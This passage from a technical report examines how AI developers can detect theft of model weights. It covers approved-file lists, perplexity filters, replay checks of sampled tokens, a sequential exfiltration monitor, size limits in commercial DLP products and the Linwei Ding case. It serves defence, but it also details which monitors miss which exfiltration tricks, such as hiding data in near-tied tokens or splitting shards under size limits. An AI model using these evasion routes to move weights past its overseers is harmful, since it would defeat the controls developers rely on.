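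### Allowing only approved files

When a server hands out fixed files, such as manuals or software downloads, the expected content can be listed in advance. *Glavlit* (Schear, Kintana and colleagues) describes a system in which someone with authority approves each file before it can leave. The system splits each approved file into 1,024-byte chunks and stores a hash of each chunk. A device at the network boundary hashes the chunks of every outgoing file and cuts the connection if a hash doesn't match.

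This method reverses fingerprint matching by indexing the permitted files instead of the secret ones, so altering a file gets it blocked instead of helping it evade detection. All four test files would fail this check unless someone had approved them.

An approved file still travels inside a web response, whose header fields can vary. A compromised server could use that variation to send information, so the system allows only a fixed set of headers and checks their values against the request and the file. Schear and colleagues estimate the risk for a server with two connections, eight possible responses and 8 milliseconds per response. Each response can carry $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, which makes

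$$\frac{2 \times 3}{0.008} = 750 \text{ bits per second}.$$

(The paper gives 48, but its formula multiplies by the response time instead of dividing by it.) At that rate, the 125 GB copy from the previous section would take about 42 years. With 10,000 connections it would take three days, so a busy server does need the header checks.

Schear and colleagues suggest a way to check web pages assembled from approved pieces, but they consider it intractable to check arbitrary generated content, which is what a chatbot produces. A looser rule that checks only the format would stop a shard renamed as a video, but not data hidden inside a valid video.

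### How much of a web request is new

Most of what a browser sends is predictable. *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009) uses this predictability to measure how much information a computer could be leaking through web requests. A patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (Borders, 2009), describes the technique in detail.

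The software predicts each request from the protocol's rules, the computer's earlier requests and the pages that servers have returned. It then counts only the edits needed to turn the predicted request into the real one, plus the information in the timing. The browser's version and language rarely change, so they count in full only once. Cookies should repeat what the server set earlier. The address usually comes from a link on a page the browser has already loaded, so only the choice of link is new information.

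Suppose a page has 64 links and the user clicks one within three seconds of the last request. The software counts 2 bits for the type of link, $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits for the link itself and 6 bits for the timing. That makes 14 bits, or less than 2 bytes, for a request that might be 1,000 bytes long.

Borders reports a test on 507,505 requests from ten people over 30 days.

| What the software counts | Average per request |
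|---|---|
| Every byte | 980 bytes |
| Everything except standard headers | 243 bytes |
| What remains after gzip compression against earlier traffic | 132 bytes |
| Differences from the expected request | 15.8 bytes |

Only 1.6% of the bytes remained, or about 27 KB per person per day. A thief who sent an extra 27 KB a day from one laptop would need more than 12,000 years to move 125 GB. Uploaded files count in full, encrypted or not, so a 5 GB shard would stand out. But it would also stand out in an ordinary byte count, so the method mainly helps with small, slow leaks. Borders estimates that a leak that could otherwise hide in a week of traffic would have to be spread over a year.

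The result depends on how well the software imitates a browser. Borders and Prakash describe an earlier version in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*. It read the links in a page but didn't run its scripts, and it left 37,218 bytes unexplained in a half-hour webmail session. The later version ran the scripts and left 3,964 bytes unexplained in the same session. Websites rely on scripts much more now than in 2009, so the 1.6% figure may no longer hold.

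The software also has to read the requests, which usually means decrypting TLS at a proxy. The prototype handled 1.7 megabits per second on a laptop, nearly 6,000 times too slow for a full 10-gigabit link. The method works poorly for email because most of a message is free text, which can't be predicted from the protocol.

### Scoring text by perplexity

A language model can judge free text by how probable it is. The usual measure is perplexity. If a text has $N$ tokens and the model gives token $t_i$ a probability $p(t_i)$ after reading the tokens before it, then

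$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i)\right).$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 10, the text has a perplexity of 10. Tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 typically have a perplexity of 100,000 or more, because no model can predict them better than chance. Weights written out as text would look similarly improbable.

Rinberg and colleagues describe a filter that one of them proposed in 2024. It scores outgoing messages with a model trained on ordinary ones and flags those with high perplexity. The filter takes little compute to run and should catch crude attempts to send out weights.

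Legitimate text can also be improbable. Protein sequences, serial numbers and tables of measurements can all score high, and the answer to a request for 50 random passwords should look like noise. Including the user's question in the filter's input would help with some of these cases, but it might also let stolen weights through, because a thief can ask for random characters too.

The filter also misses thefts. A perplexity of 10 leaves $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of uncertainty per token, and a thief can in principle hide that much data in each token without making the text look improbable. In 30 KB of text, or roughly 7,500 tokens, this comes to about 3 KB, a tenth of the text, which is the share Brown and colleagues assumed a thief could use. Rinberg and colleagues expect a capable attacker to keep the perplexity normal.

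A developer could arguably make better use of the small model by compressing the answers with it. Text with a perplexity of 10 shrinks to about 3.3 bits per token, and a machine outside the protected network can decompress it. The developer can then set a lower cap on outbound data.

### Replay checks

A monitor can check output much more precisely by recomputing it than by judging whether it looks normal. In *Towards Practical Avoidance of Information Leakage in Enterprise Networks*, Croft and Caesar proposed running two copies of a network, one without the private data, and comparing what they send. This works only if both copies behave identically when nothing is wrong. A language model comes close to meeting that condition, though most networks don't.

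A model gives every possible next token a score. One common way to choose among them is to add a random number to each score and take the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. Suppose a model is continuing "The cat sat on the":

| Candidate | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
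| mat | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| roof | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A model's choice of each token looks random to the user, but anyone with the model, the prompt and the random seed can work out what that token should be. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, a separate server logs every prompt, answer and seed. A trusted machine then recomputes a random sample of the answers and counts the mismatches.

Checking an answer takes less work than writing it. The trusted machine already has the full text, so it can compute the scores for every position in one pass, typically with 3 to 10 times the throughput of generation. If the server sent "mat" where the trusted machine would have chosen "sofa", the machine records a mismatch and continues from "mat", so one difference doesn't make the rest of the answer look wrong.

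Honest servers also produce mismatches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits, and graphics processors change the order depending on their workload. This hardly matters when the top two candidate tokens score 3.1 and 2.4, but it can reverse their ranking when the scores are almost equal. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, rounding left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions.

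#### How much an answer can hide

A thief who wants to avoid detection can send only tokens that the check accepts. If it accepts $|A_t|$ tokens at position $t$, the answer can hide at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits}.$$

A position with one acceptable token contributes no bits, because $\log_2 1 = 0$. This limit holds even if the thief and an outside accomplice both know the seed.

Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter limits on how much an accomplice who doesn't know it can leak. In their simplified model, a share $p$ of positions have $q$ acceptable tokens and the rest have one. If the server has too little time to search for convenient answers, the limit is only slightly above $p \log_2 q$ bits per token. With $p = 0.02$ and $q = 2$, this is 0.02 bits, compared with about 16 bits if the thief could send any token.

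The remaining bound is for a design in which a trusted system releases the random numbers one token at a time, so that the server can't look ahead. This bound should be the tightest, but with the same values the printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token, probably because the formula contains an error. Treating the positions without a choice as random noise, as the proof describes, gives about 0.0003 bits.

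The researchers also measured the general limit on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could hide less than 0.5% of the data that unrestricted tokens could carry, while the check wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest tokens. They calculate that stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

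At 5 GB a day (0.5% of 1,000 GB), the plain and encrypted test files would each take 400 days to send, the losslessly compressed file 260 days, the 4-bit file 100 days and the 125 GB copy 25 days. These figures assume that every answer reaches the thief. If the thief controls only 0.2% of the users of a service that sends 3 TB of text a day, the limit is about 30 MB a day, and the 125 GB copy would take 11 years. Under the same assumptions but without replay checks, it would take seven months.

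#### What has to be trustworthy

The developer needs to check only some of the answers. If 1% of them contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, since $1 - 0.99^{460} \approx 0.99$. One suspicious answer is weak evidence, but a sample of 12,460 would very likely include at least 100 answers with hidden data. The thief must not be able to predict which answers the developer will check.

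Several other parts of the system must also be outside the thief's control. The log must accurately record the data that was sent out, the seeds must come from a trusted source, and the checking machine must run the right model. Rinberg and colleagues require that every outgoing message match an incoming request. Their check doesn't cover information in the timing of messages, so they recommend sending replies at a steady pace to limit it.

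The checking machine can be slow and almost completely isolated, which makes it easier to protect than an inference server. It can also reveal ordinary software faults, so a developer has a reason to run it even if nobody tries to steal the model.

### Adding up evidence over many answers

If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token means that about 5% of honest 500-token answers will contain at least one flagged token. On a busy service, raising an alarm for each of these answers would be useless. Rinberg and colleagues left developers to decide how to combine the evidence.

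*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a test for this. The test looks for answers with mismatches where the top two totals were far apart, since rounding rarely explains those. The researchers used 125 honest answers from each model to set seven thresholds for "far apart", and another 125 to estimate how often an honest answer passes each threshold. They then took a cautious upper limit, $q$, for each rate.

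The monitor keeps a score for each threshold, starting at 1. After every answer it multiplies the score by

$$1 + \lambda (A - q),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. The bet size $\lambda$ depends only on earlier answers and can't exceed $0.5/q$. If $q$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 5, an answer that passes multiplies the score by 5.5, and one that doesn't halves it. When 10% of answers pass, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so honest traffic gives the score no tendency to grow.

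The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. If the limits $q$ are correct, honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching that level. Adding another 0.5% for the chance that a limit is too low brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 1%. Unlike an ordinary false-alarm rate, this 1% covers the whole life of the monitor, provided that the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay as they were during calibration.

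#### What the test caught

The researchers simulated attacks on four models and drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each setting. An attacker who didn't know the seed triggered an alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. The monitor never raised an alarm on honest streams.

An attacker who knows the seed can make the changes resemble honest mismatches. The table shows the share of streams in which the monitor caught this attacker within 250 answers, with the amount of hidden data per token in brackets.

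| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007 bits) | 46% (0.018 bits) | 100% (0.036 bits) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010 bits) | 100% (0.026 bits) | 100% (0.047 bits) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010 bits) | 0% (0.024 bits) | 2% (0.046 bits) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007 bits) | 0% (0.017 bits) | 0% (0.030 bits) |

OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their honest answers had three to four times as many mismatches per token as those of the other two models, which gave the attacker more mismatches to hide among. Rounding may occasionally send a token to different parameters and so produce a larger difference, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. The question matters because many very large models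 use this design.

For comparison, the researchers tried raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous. This rule missed every attack by the less informed attacker and raised a false alarm on every matching honest stream. The comparison is a little unfair because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed this rule, but it shows why combining evidence matters.

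The small calibration set probably explains some of the missed attacks. Even if none of the 125 honest answers passes a threshold, the cautious limit for that threshold is still about 5.6%. Running the monitor longer will never build up evidence against an attack that stays below the limit. With 10,000 calibration answers, which a developer could easily collect, the limit could fall to about 0.07%. However, the researchers ran one request at a time. A busy server handles many together, which tends to cause more honest mismatches and would make attacks harder to detect.

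The data rates that go undetected are very low for stealing a whole model. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief controlling 0.2% of 100 million users would get about 6 MB a day, and the 125 GB copy would take about 60 years. But a small secret such as a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 17 answers of 500 tokens, and that key could be all the thief needed if they already had an encrypted backup of the weights.

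### Traffic with no expected content

Replay checks suit inference servers because the developer has the model, the prompt and the seed, and so can recompute the output. The published tests cover only text. An image-generation service would need to measure how much its images vary between runs when nothing is hidden in them. Because images contain far more data than text, even a small share of unexplained variation could hide a lot of weight data.

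Approved lists and strict formats suit other machines with narrow jobs, such as a download server or a system that sends billing records. A developer can also narrow a machine's job. If the machines that hold weights can send only text answers and a few fixed-format logs, a check can account for nearly everything that leaves them.

General staff traffic has no comparable reference to check against. When a researcher sends a new dataset to a university, no trusted machine can recompute it, and a validly formatted file can contain almost any numbers. Even a backup that the developer can decrypt is hard to check without a trustworthy copy of the source, and a backup of a weight server may legitimately contain the weights. For this traffic, the developer has to rely on who is sending the data, where it is going and how much is being sent.

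## How commercial data loss prevention tools handle large binary files, and their record

Companies usually monitor general staff traffic with a DLP product. It may combine an agent on each laptop, a link to the intercepting proxy and an index of confidential files, so an AI developer that owns one already has much of what it needs to catch stolen weights. However, vendors designed these products to find personal data and documents, and most of them fully inspect only files far smaller than a weight shard.

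### What the products look for

The simplest rules look for patterns in text. VMware supplies more than 340 "dictionaries" with its web security service, in categories such as financial data, health care and personal information. The dictionaries combine pattern matching with checksums, context scoring and fuzzy logic. A payment card number, for example, usually has 16 digits and must pass the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits, which must total a multiple of 10. For the short number 1826, the sum is 2 + 8 + 4 + 6 = 20, so it passes. One random number in ten also passes, so the software also checks for context, such as the word "Visa" nearby.

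Weights will practically never trigger a rule like this. In random bytes, the chance that 16 in a row are all digits is

$$\left(\frac{10}{256}\right)^{16} \approx 3 \times 10^{-23},$$

so only about one 5 GB shard in seven trillion would contain such a run, even before the Luhn check.

Exact data matching protects database records. A company exports a table, such as its customer list, and the product stores hashes of the entries. The product raises an alarm when entries from the same row, for example a name and an account number, appear together in an upload. One of Fortinet's published examples uses this method to stop secret access tokens from leaking through web uploads.

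For whole documents, companies use indexed document matching, a commercial relative of the fingerprinting described earlier. Broadcom's *What is the difference between 100% match and 'matched exactly* sets out the rules for Symantec DLP, a product that Broadcom owns. A partial match requires only a chosen share of a document's content, between 10% and 90%, and the file format doesn't matter. But partial matching works only on text-based files. A binary file can have only an exact match, which means that its MD5 hash, its length and its format must all equal those of an indexed file. (MD5 is an old hash function, and researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. That hardly matters here, because a thief wants to avoid a match, not create one.)

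A shard that someone uploads unchanged would meet all three conditions, but the exact match has the same weakness as any other whole-file hash.

Some rules are narrow even for text. Cloudflare (2026) notes that its source code detection works on standalone source files but doesn't find code inside a Word document or a chat message.

A developer could write its own keyword rule for a tensor name from the safetensors header, such as `self_attn.q_proj.weight`, which might catch a complete shard. An administrator could set this up in a few minutes, and it's probably the easiest improvement available. The rule works only if the product reads the start of a very large file and treats an unfamiliar format as text, and a developer can't safely assume that it does either.

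### Size limits

Extracting text from a file takes memory and time, so products limit the size of the files they process. Broadcom's *Maximum Size for File Processing in DLP* gives Symantec's default limit as 30 MB. The agent on a laptop checks each file's size first and does not send anything larger to detection. An administrator can raise the limit, although Broadcom warns that doing so may strain resources.

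Symantec's network server limits the size of both the file and the content it extracts from the file. Both limits default to 30 MB and can be set no higher than 2,047 MB, so a 5 GB shard of model weights is more than twice the maximum.

Broadcom gives conflicting descriptions of how the server handles an oversized file. The page on maximum sizes states in one place that the server scans the first 30 MB where possible, and in another that it ignores the file. Broadcom's *How DLP handles large files using IDM* describes a third behaviour for files the server can't open, in which it treats the first 30 MB as a normal document and looks for an exact match on the rest. These descriptions may apply to different settings or versions. A company that depends on the answer can test this by sending a large file.

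For a zip archive, the Symantec agent extracts the files and compares each one, rather than the whole archive, with the size limit. It would therefore fully inspect a 5 GB zip of holiday photos, since each photo is small, but skip a zip containing a single 5 GB shard of model weights.

Forcepoint, another large DLP vendor, lists some of its functions as having no size limit, but qualifies this for files above 100 MB. According to Forcepoint's *File Size Limits*, in the manual for version 9.0, the software searches those files only for their name, size and binary fingerprint. It computes the fingerprint from the first and last 5 MB of the file, and raises an incident only for a 100% match.

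That fingerprint covers 10 MB of a 5 GB shard, or 0.2%. It is very fast to compute and should identify an untouched copy reliably. But it matches only if all of the roughly five million BF16 weights in those 10 MB are the same as in the indexed file. In the reinforcement learning runs described earlier, about 1% of weights changed at each step, which would be about 50,000 of those five million, so a developer would have to index every new checkpoint. The first 5 MB also includes the header, so saving the same weights with different tensor names would change the fingerprint too.

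Skyhigh Security sells a cloud service that scans web traffic and files in online applications. According to its *DLP File Processing*, the service fully scans files up to 50 MB, or 250 MB for customers who buy the advanced plan. Above the limit, it checks only details such as the file's name, extension and size, though it can sometimes still identify the true file type from the opening bytes. In Skyhigh's examples, this works for truncated PDF and MP4 files but not for Word documents. Keyword rules for online applications cover only the first 30 MB of a file, even for customers with the higher limit.

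Skyhigh also says it can read the name of a PDF inside a tar archive that is too large to scan, but cannot read the PDF's name, size or type if the archive is a zip. This is probably because tar puts each file's name just before its contents, while zip keeps its main index at the end, which a truncated scan never reaches. Zipping a shard would therefore hide its `.safetensors` name from a rule that looks for it, although the archive's size would remain visible.

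Cisco's document index accepts only files made up entirely of encoded text characters, according to *Limitations*, a help page for its Secure Access service last updated in August 2025. Weights don't meet this requirement in any useful sense. The six weights in the earlier chunking example fail at the third byte when read as UTF-8, the most common text encoding. By default, the index also holds at most 1 GB of text for the whole organisation, one two-thousandth of the size of the plain BF16 model, though Cisco will raise that limit at no cost.

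| Product | Documented limit | What happens to a 5 GB shard |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec, laptop agent | 30 MB by default | The agent ignores it |
| Symantec, network server | 30 MB by default, 2,047 MB at most | The server ignores it or reads only part of it |
| Forcepoint 9.0 | 100 MB | The software checks its name, its size and 10 MB of its contents |
| Skyhigh | 50 MB, or 250 MB with the advanced plan | The service checks its name, extension and size, and sometimes its type |
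| Cisco Secure Access | 1 GB of indexed text in total | The developer can't add it to the document index |

These limits are all settings or design choices that vendors change, so an administrator should check the manual for the version in use. With 50 GB shards, the current default in Hugging Face's library, a file would exceed the limits by ten times as much.

The size limits suit the products' purpose, because hardly any contracts or spreadsheets exceed 30 MB, and those that do usually contain something recognisable in their first 30 MB. Recognising model weights doesn't require reading the whole file either. A statistical test can distinguish plain BF16 weights from random noise using about 40 bytes, and 30 MB contains 15 million weights. A vendor could add such a test without raising any limit, provided the software sampled large files instead of skipping them.

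Raising the file size limit for inspection would achieve very little without adding a test for model weights. If upload software splits a 5 GB shard into 500 pieces of 10 MB, each piece is below every limit in the table. A product that treats each piece as a separate file will inspect all of them, find no card numbers or document text, and let them through.

### Blocking files that the product can't scan

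A company can also set its DLP product to restrict any file the product can't read. In March 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced an option in Purview Endpoint DLP, its product for staff computers, that lets administrators apply "blanket protection" to files the software can't scan. This is a commercial version of the ban on unreadable data discussed earlier.

In principle, the option covers all four test files. Purview presumably can't read the safetensors format or a thief's ciphertext, so the plain, 4-bit and encrypted copies should all count as unscannable. The compressed copy should too, unless it is in a format Purview can open, such as zip.

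How well a rule against unscannable files works depends largely on how the software identifies them. The setting's name in Microsoft's notice, "Apply restrictions to only unsupported file extensions", suggests that the decision depends at least partly on the file's extension. If so, Microsoft's rule would restrict a `.safetensors` shard but might not restrict the same shard renamed with a `.pdf` extension. It is also unclear whether a file of a supported type counts as unscannable when it is merely too large. An administrator could test both cases in an afternoon with a few dummy files.

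The option protects only machines that run Microsoft's agent, such as employee laptops. It may be the most useful setting in any of these products against a careless employee, but it doesn't stop an intruder who sends weights from an inference server.

A rule on file size is even simpler. Fortinet's examples include a rule that logs downloads larger than 500 KB, and a developer could set a similar one for uploads above 1 GB. Forcepoint and Skyhigh still check the size of files that are too large for them to read in full, so a size rule works on those files too. It would flag a 5 GB shard of any of the four test files, along with every large video and backup. It would miss a shard sent in small pieces, although flow records would still show the total amount sent.

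### Attack simulations

Vendors' manuals describe what a well-configured product can do. The largest body of evidence on how companies' defences perform in practice comes from Picus Security, which sells attack simulations. Its software imitates an attacker inside a customer's network and records whether the defences block each action, log it or raise an alert.

Picus Security (2025) reported that its customers' defences stopped only 3% of simulated attempts to steal data, down from 9% in 2024. The figure rose to 7% in 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*). The 2025 report covered more than 160 million simulations run from January to June, and the 2026 report covered more than 338 million from the same months. Both totals include other kinds of attack as well as data theft. Customers ran the simulations on their live networks, and Picus's researchers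 analysed the results.

The table combines figures from Picus's announcement, Mitchell, and Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*. Only the top row is specific to data theft.

| Picus score | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft attempts blocked | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| All simulated attacks blocked | 69% | 62% | 69% |
| All simulated attacks logged | 54% | 54% | 58% |
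| All simulated attacks that raised an alert | 12% | 14% | 14% |

Picus Security didn't test model weights. Its *Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Testing* lists personal data, payment card data, source code and critical operating system data, in formats such as PDF, XLSX and DOCX. DLP products were built to recognise these files, so unfamiliar content doesn't explain the low scores. A company whose rules let a spreadsheet of card numbers through has little reason to expect them to stop a binary file. However, a theft of terabytes could trigger a volume alarm that a small test document would not.

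The scores measure companies' defences as they are set up, so they are weaker evidence of what a DLP product can do at its best. Some customers may have no DLP product, or may have set theirs to record suspicious uploads without blocking them, since wrongly blocking a file interrupts someone's work. An unblocked attempt may still have raised an alert, but across all types of attack only 14% did.

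Picus also has a commercial interest in poor results, because they help sell its tests. Its customers aren't a random sample of companies, and they choose which simulations to run and how often. The changes from 9% to 3% to 7% could come from different customers or tests as easily as from different defences. It is safer to conclude only that the figure stayed below 10% in all three years, while the overall score never fell below 62%.

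The 7% figure is an average across many companies and many kinds of test, so it also doesn't give the chance of stopping each shard.

In *How to Prevent Attackers from Stealing Data in Plain Sight*, Özarslan blames the poor results on outdated or untested DLP rules and shallow monitoring of encrypted connections and cloud services. He co-founded Picus, which sells the kind of testing he recommends, but the explanation is plausible. He says security teams focus on keeping attackers out and test their controls on outgoing data less.

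SafeBreach, which also sells attack simulations, is more positive about DLP. It advises companies not to rely only on software that looks for attacks on individual computers, and writes that network inspection and DLP controls "deliver an outsized impact over endpoint alone" (SafeBreach, 2026). The two firms' findings are compatible, because defences that stop few thefts on average can still be very valuable at the companies that configure and test them.

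#### Logged attacks that raised no alert

In 2026 tests, companies logged 58% of simulated attacks but raised alerts for only 14%. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) attributes 49% of detection rule failures to performance problems, up from 24% a year earlier, and 41% to problems with collecting logs, down from 50%.

The gap between logging and alerting varied greatly by sector. In the 2025 results that Help Net Security describes, government and non-profit organisations logged 73% of attacks and raised alerts for 50%. Professional services firms logged slightly more, 76%, but raised alerts for only 5%. Both groups logged enough to notice most attacks, so the difference must come mainly from their rules and how well they maintained them.

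The 2026 report also found that companies stopped only about one in ten quiet attempts to explore a network and collect data from it. This matters for insider theft because an employee using confidential files for work looks much the same as one gathering them to steal. Underhill notes that noisier actions were much easier to stop. Companies blocked about 90% of attempts to take over other machines by running services on them remotely.

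### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure past a working DLP system for almost a year. The files were documents rather than model weights, and they described Google's custom AI chips, the networking hardware that connects its machines, and the software that runs thousands of chips as one supercomputer.

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) is the most detailed account. It contains prosecutors' allegations, but a jury later convicted Ding on every count. According to the indictment, Google had a DLP system that monitored and logged certain transfers into and out of its network. Google also logged employees' uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and used automated tools and human analysts to look for malicious activity.

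Ding uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied the contents of each file into Apple Notes on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs, and uploaded those. Prosecutors wrote that this method helped him evade immediate detection. As the investigation continued, their count of the files grew from more than 500 in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) to more than 1,000 in the later version.

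An exact match would have failed, because every PDF had a new hash, length and format. A partial text match of the kind Symantec offers ignores the format, so it could have recognised the PDFs if their text was still extractable and Google had indexed the originals. The public documents don't reveal which methods Google used. Choosing what to index may also have been difficult. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). If the labels were incoherent, DLP rules that relied on them would have been unreliable.

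Monitoring upload volume would have done little to expose the theft. The uploads averaged about three files a day. If a typical PDF was 1 MB, that is 3 MB a day, and the laptop probably sent far more than that in ordinary work. The whole theft would have come to about 1 GB, and the plain BF16 model is 2,000 times larger than that.

#### The upload that Google caught

On about 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed within six days. The indictment doesn't name the tool or explain what triggered the detection. It could have been the files, the account or Ding's location, since Google restricted network access for employees travelling in China. This detection is the clearest success in the case, and it shows that Google could detect an upload to a personal account under at least some conditions.

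A Google investigator questioned Ding on 8 December. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted all copies of Google's non-public information. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing on 14 December and resigned on 26 December.

Google learned from a tip on about 29 December that Ding had presented himself as the head of his own AI company at a public event for investors in Beijing. It cut off his access and searched the logs of his network activity, which no one had done before the tip. It found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, more than 19 months after the first one.

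The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* states that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which puts the download after the interview on 8 December. Google could probably have prevented the download if it had searched his upload history that day instead of three weeks later.

Investigators also found that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December while he was in China. Google had an automated check that compared the location of an employee's network login with the location of their badge scan, but the indictment doesn't mention an alert. Perhaps Ding didn't log in on those days, or his connection didn't reveal where he was.

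#### The outcome in court

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (Reuters, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

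### Failures of coverage, recognition and response

A company can miss a theft because nothing inspected the transfer, because the inspection didn't identify the theft, or because nobody acted properly on what the inspection found. These failures of coverage, recognition and response need different remedies.

A size limit that makes an agent skip every shard is a failure of coverage. The expired certificate at Equifax was another, because it left the inspection systems with traffic they couldn't read. Once someone knows about such a failure, raising the limit or renewing the certificate can fix it quickly.

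Google seems to have failed to stop Ding's uploads in 2022 and 2023 mainly because it didn't recognize what he was uploading. It had a record of the uploads, but apparently nothing marked the PDFs as confidential. A DLP product would fail in the same way if it inspected a 10 MB piece of a shard and found nothing wrong. The remedy is a better rule, such as a statistical test for weights or an index of small blocks, but the main vendors' current manuals describe neither for binary files.

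Google's response failed at the interview of 8 December. It had detected an upload and identified the person responsible, but it accepted his explanation without checking his past transfers. A company could avoid this with a rule that whenever someone is confirmed to have uploaded confidential files to a personal account, the investigator must search at least a year of that person's transfers before closing the case. The search takes very little work if the logs already exist.

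The exfiltration tests described earlier can show an AI developer where its defenses would fail. If a test transfer doesn't appear in the DLP product's logs, the failure is in coverage. If it is logged but raises no alert, the failure is in recognition. If it raises an alert that nobody investigates within a day, the failure is in response.

A developer should also repeat these tests after software updates. Help Net Security reports that many of the failed rules in Picus's 2025 data had silently stopped working because of broken integrations or outdated logic.

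### What reaches the public record

Court cases give a distorted picture of how often DLP products work. When a product blocks an upload, the company may warn or dismiss the employee, and has little reason to publicise the incident. When a company discovers a theft after it has succeeded, the company is more likely to involve the police or sue. Thefts that nobody discovers don't appear in court records.

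The effect can be large in either direction. The table shows two imaginary tools, each facing 100 attempted thefts.

| What happens | Tool that catches 80 | Tool that catches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, and the company deals with it privately | 78 | 18 |
| Caught, and the case reaches court | 2 | 2 |
| Missed, but discovered later, and the case reaches court | 5 | 5 |
| Missed, and never becomes public | 15 | 75 |

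Someone who read only the court files would see two catches and five misses for each tool and might conclude that both catch 29% of thefts. The real rates are 80% and 20%. Collecting more court cases wouldn't correct the error, because the files would still leave out the same kinds of cases.

The thieves who reach court are probably also less careful than average. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding used his own work laptop and kept the files in personal accounts on his employer's cloud service. A more careful thief would have left investigators less to find. His carelessness makes it more worrying that his uploads went unnoticed for so long, but it also makes the case weak evidence of how a DLP system would perform against a professional.

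Court documents also aren't a neutral source on security, because US law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. The prosecutors in the Ding case therefore had a reason to list Google's guards, cameras, logs and DLP system, and the defence had a reason to emphasise the 160,000 people with access. Neither side needed to establish how many uploads the DLP system normally caught.

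Picus's simulations avoid part of this bias, because the firm knows how many attempts its software made, including those nobody noticed. But the simulations are also biased by who buys the tests and what the tests contain. An AI developer could provide evidence that neither the courts nor the testing firms have produced by running similar tests with files the size of real weight shards and publishing how many attempts its tools logged, flagged and stopped.
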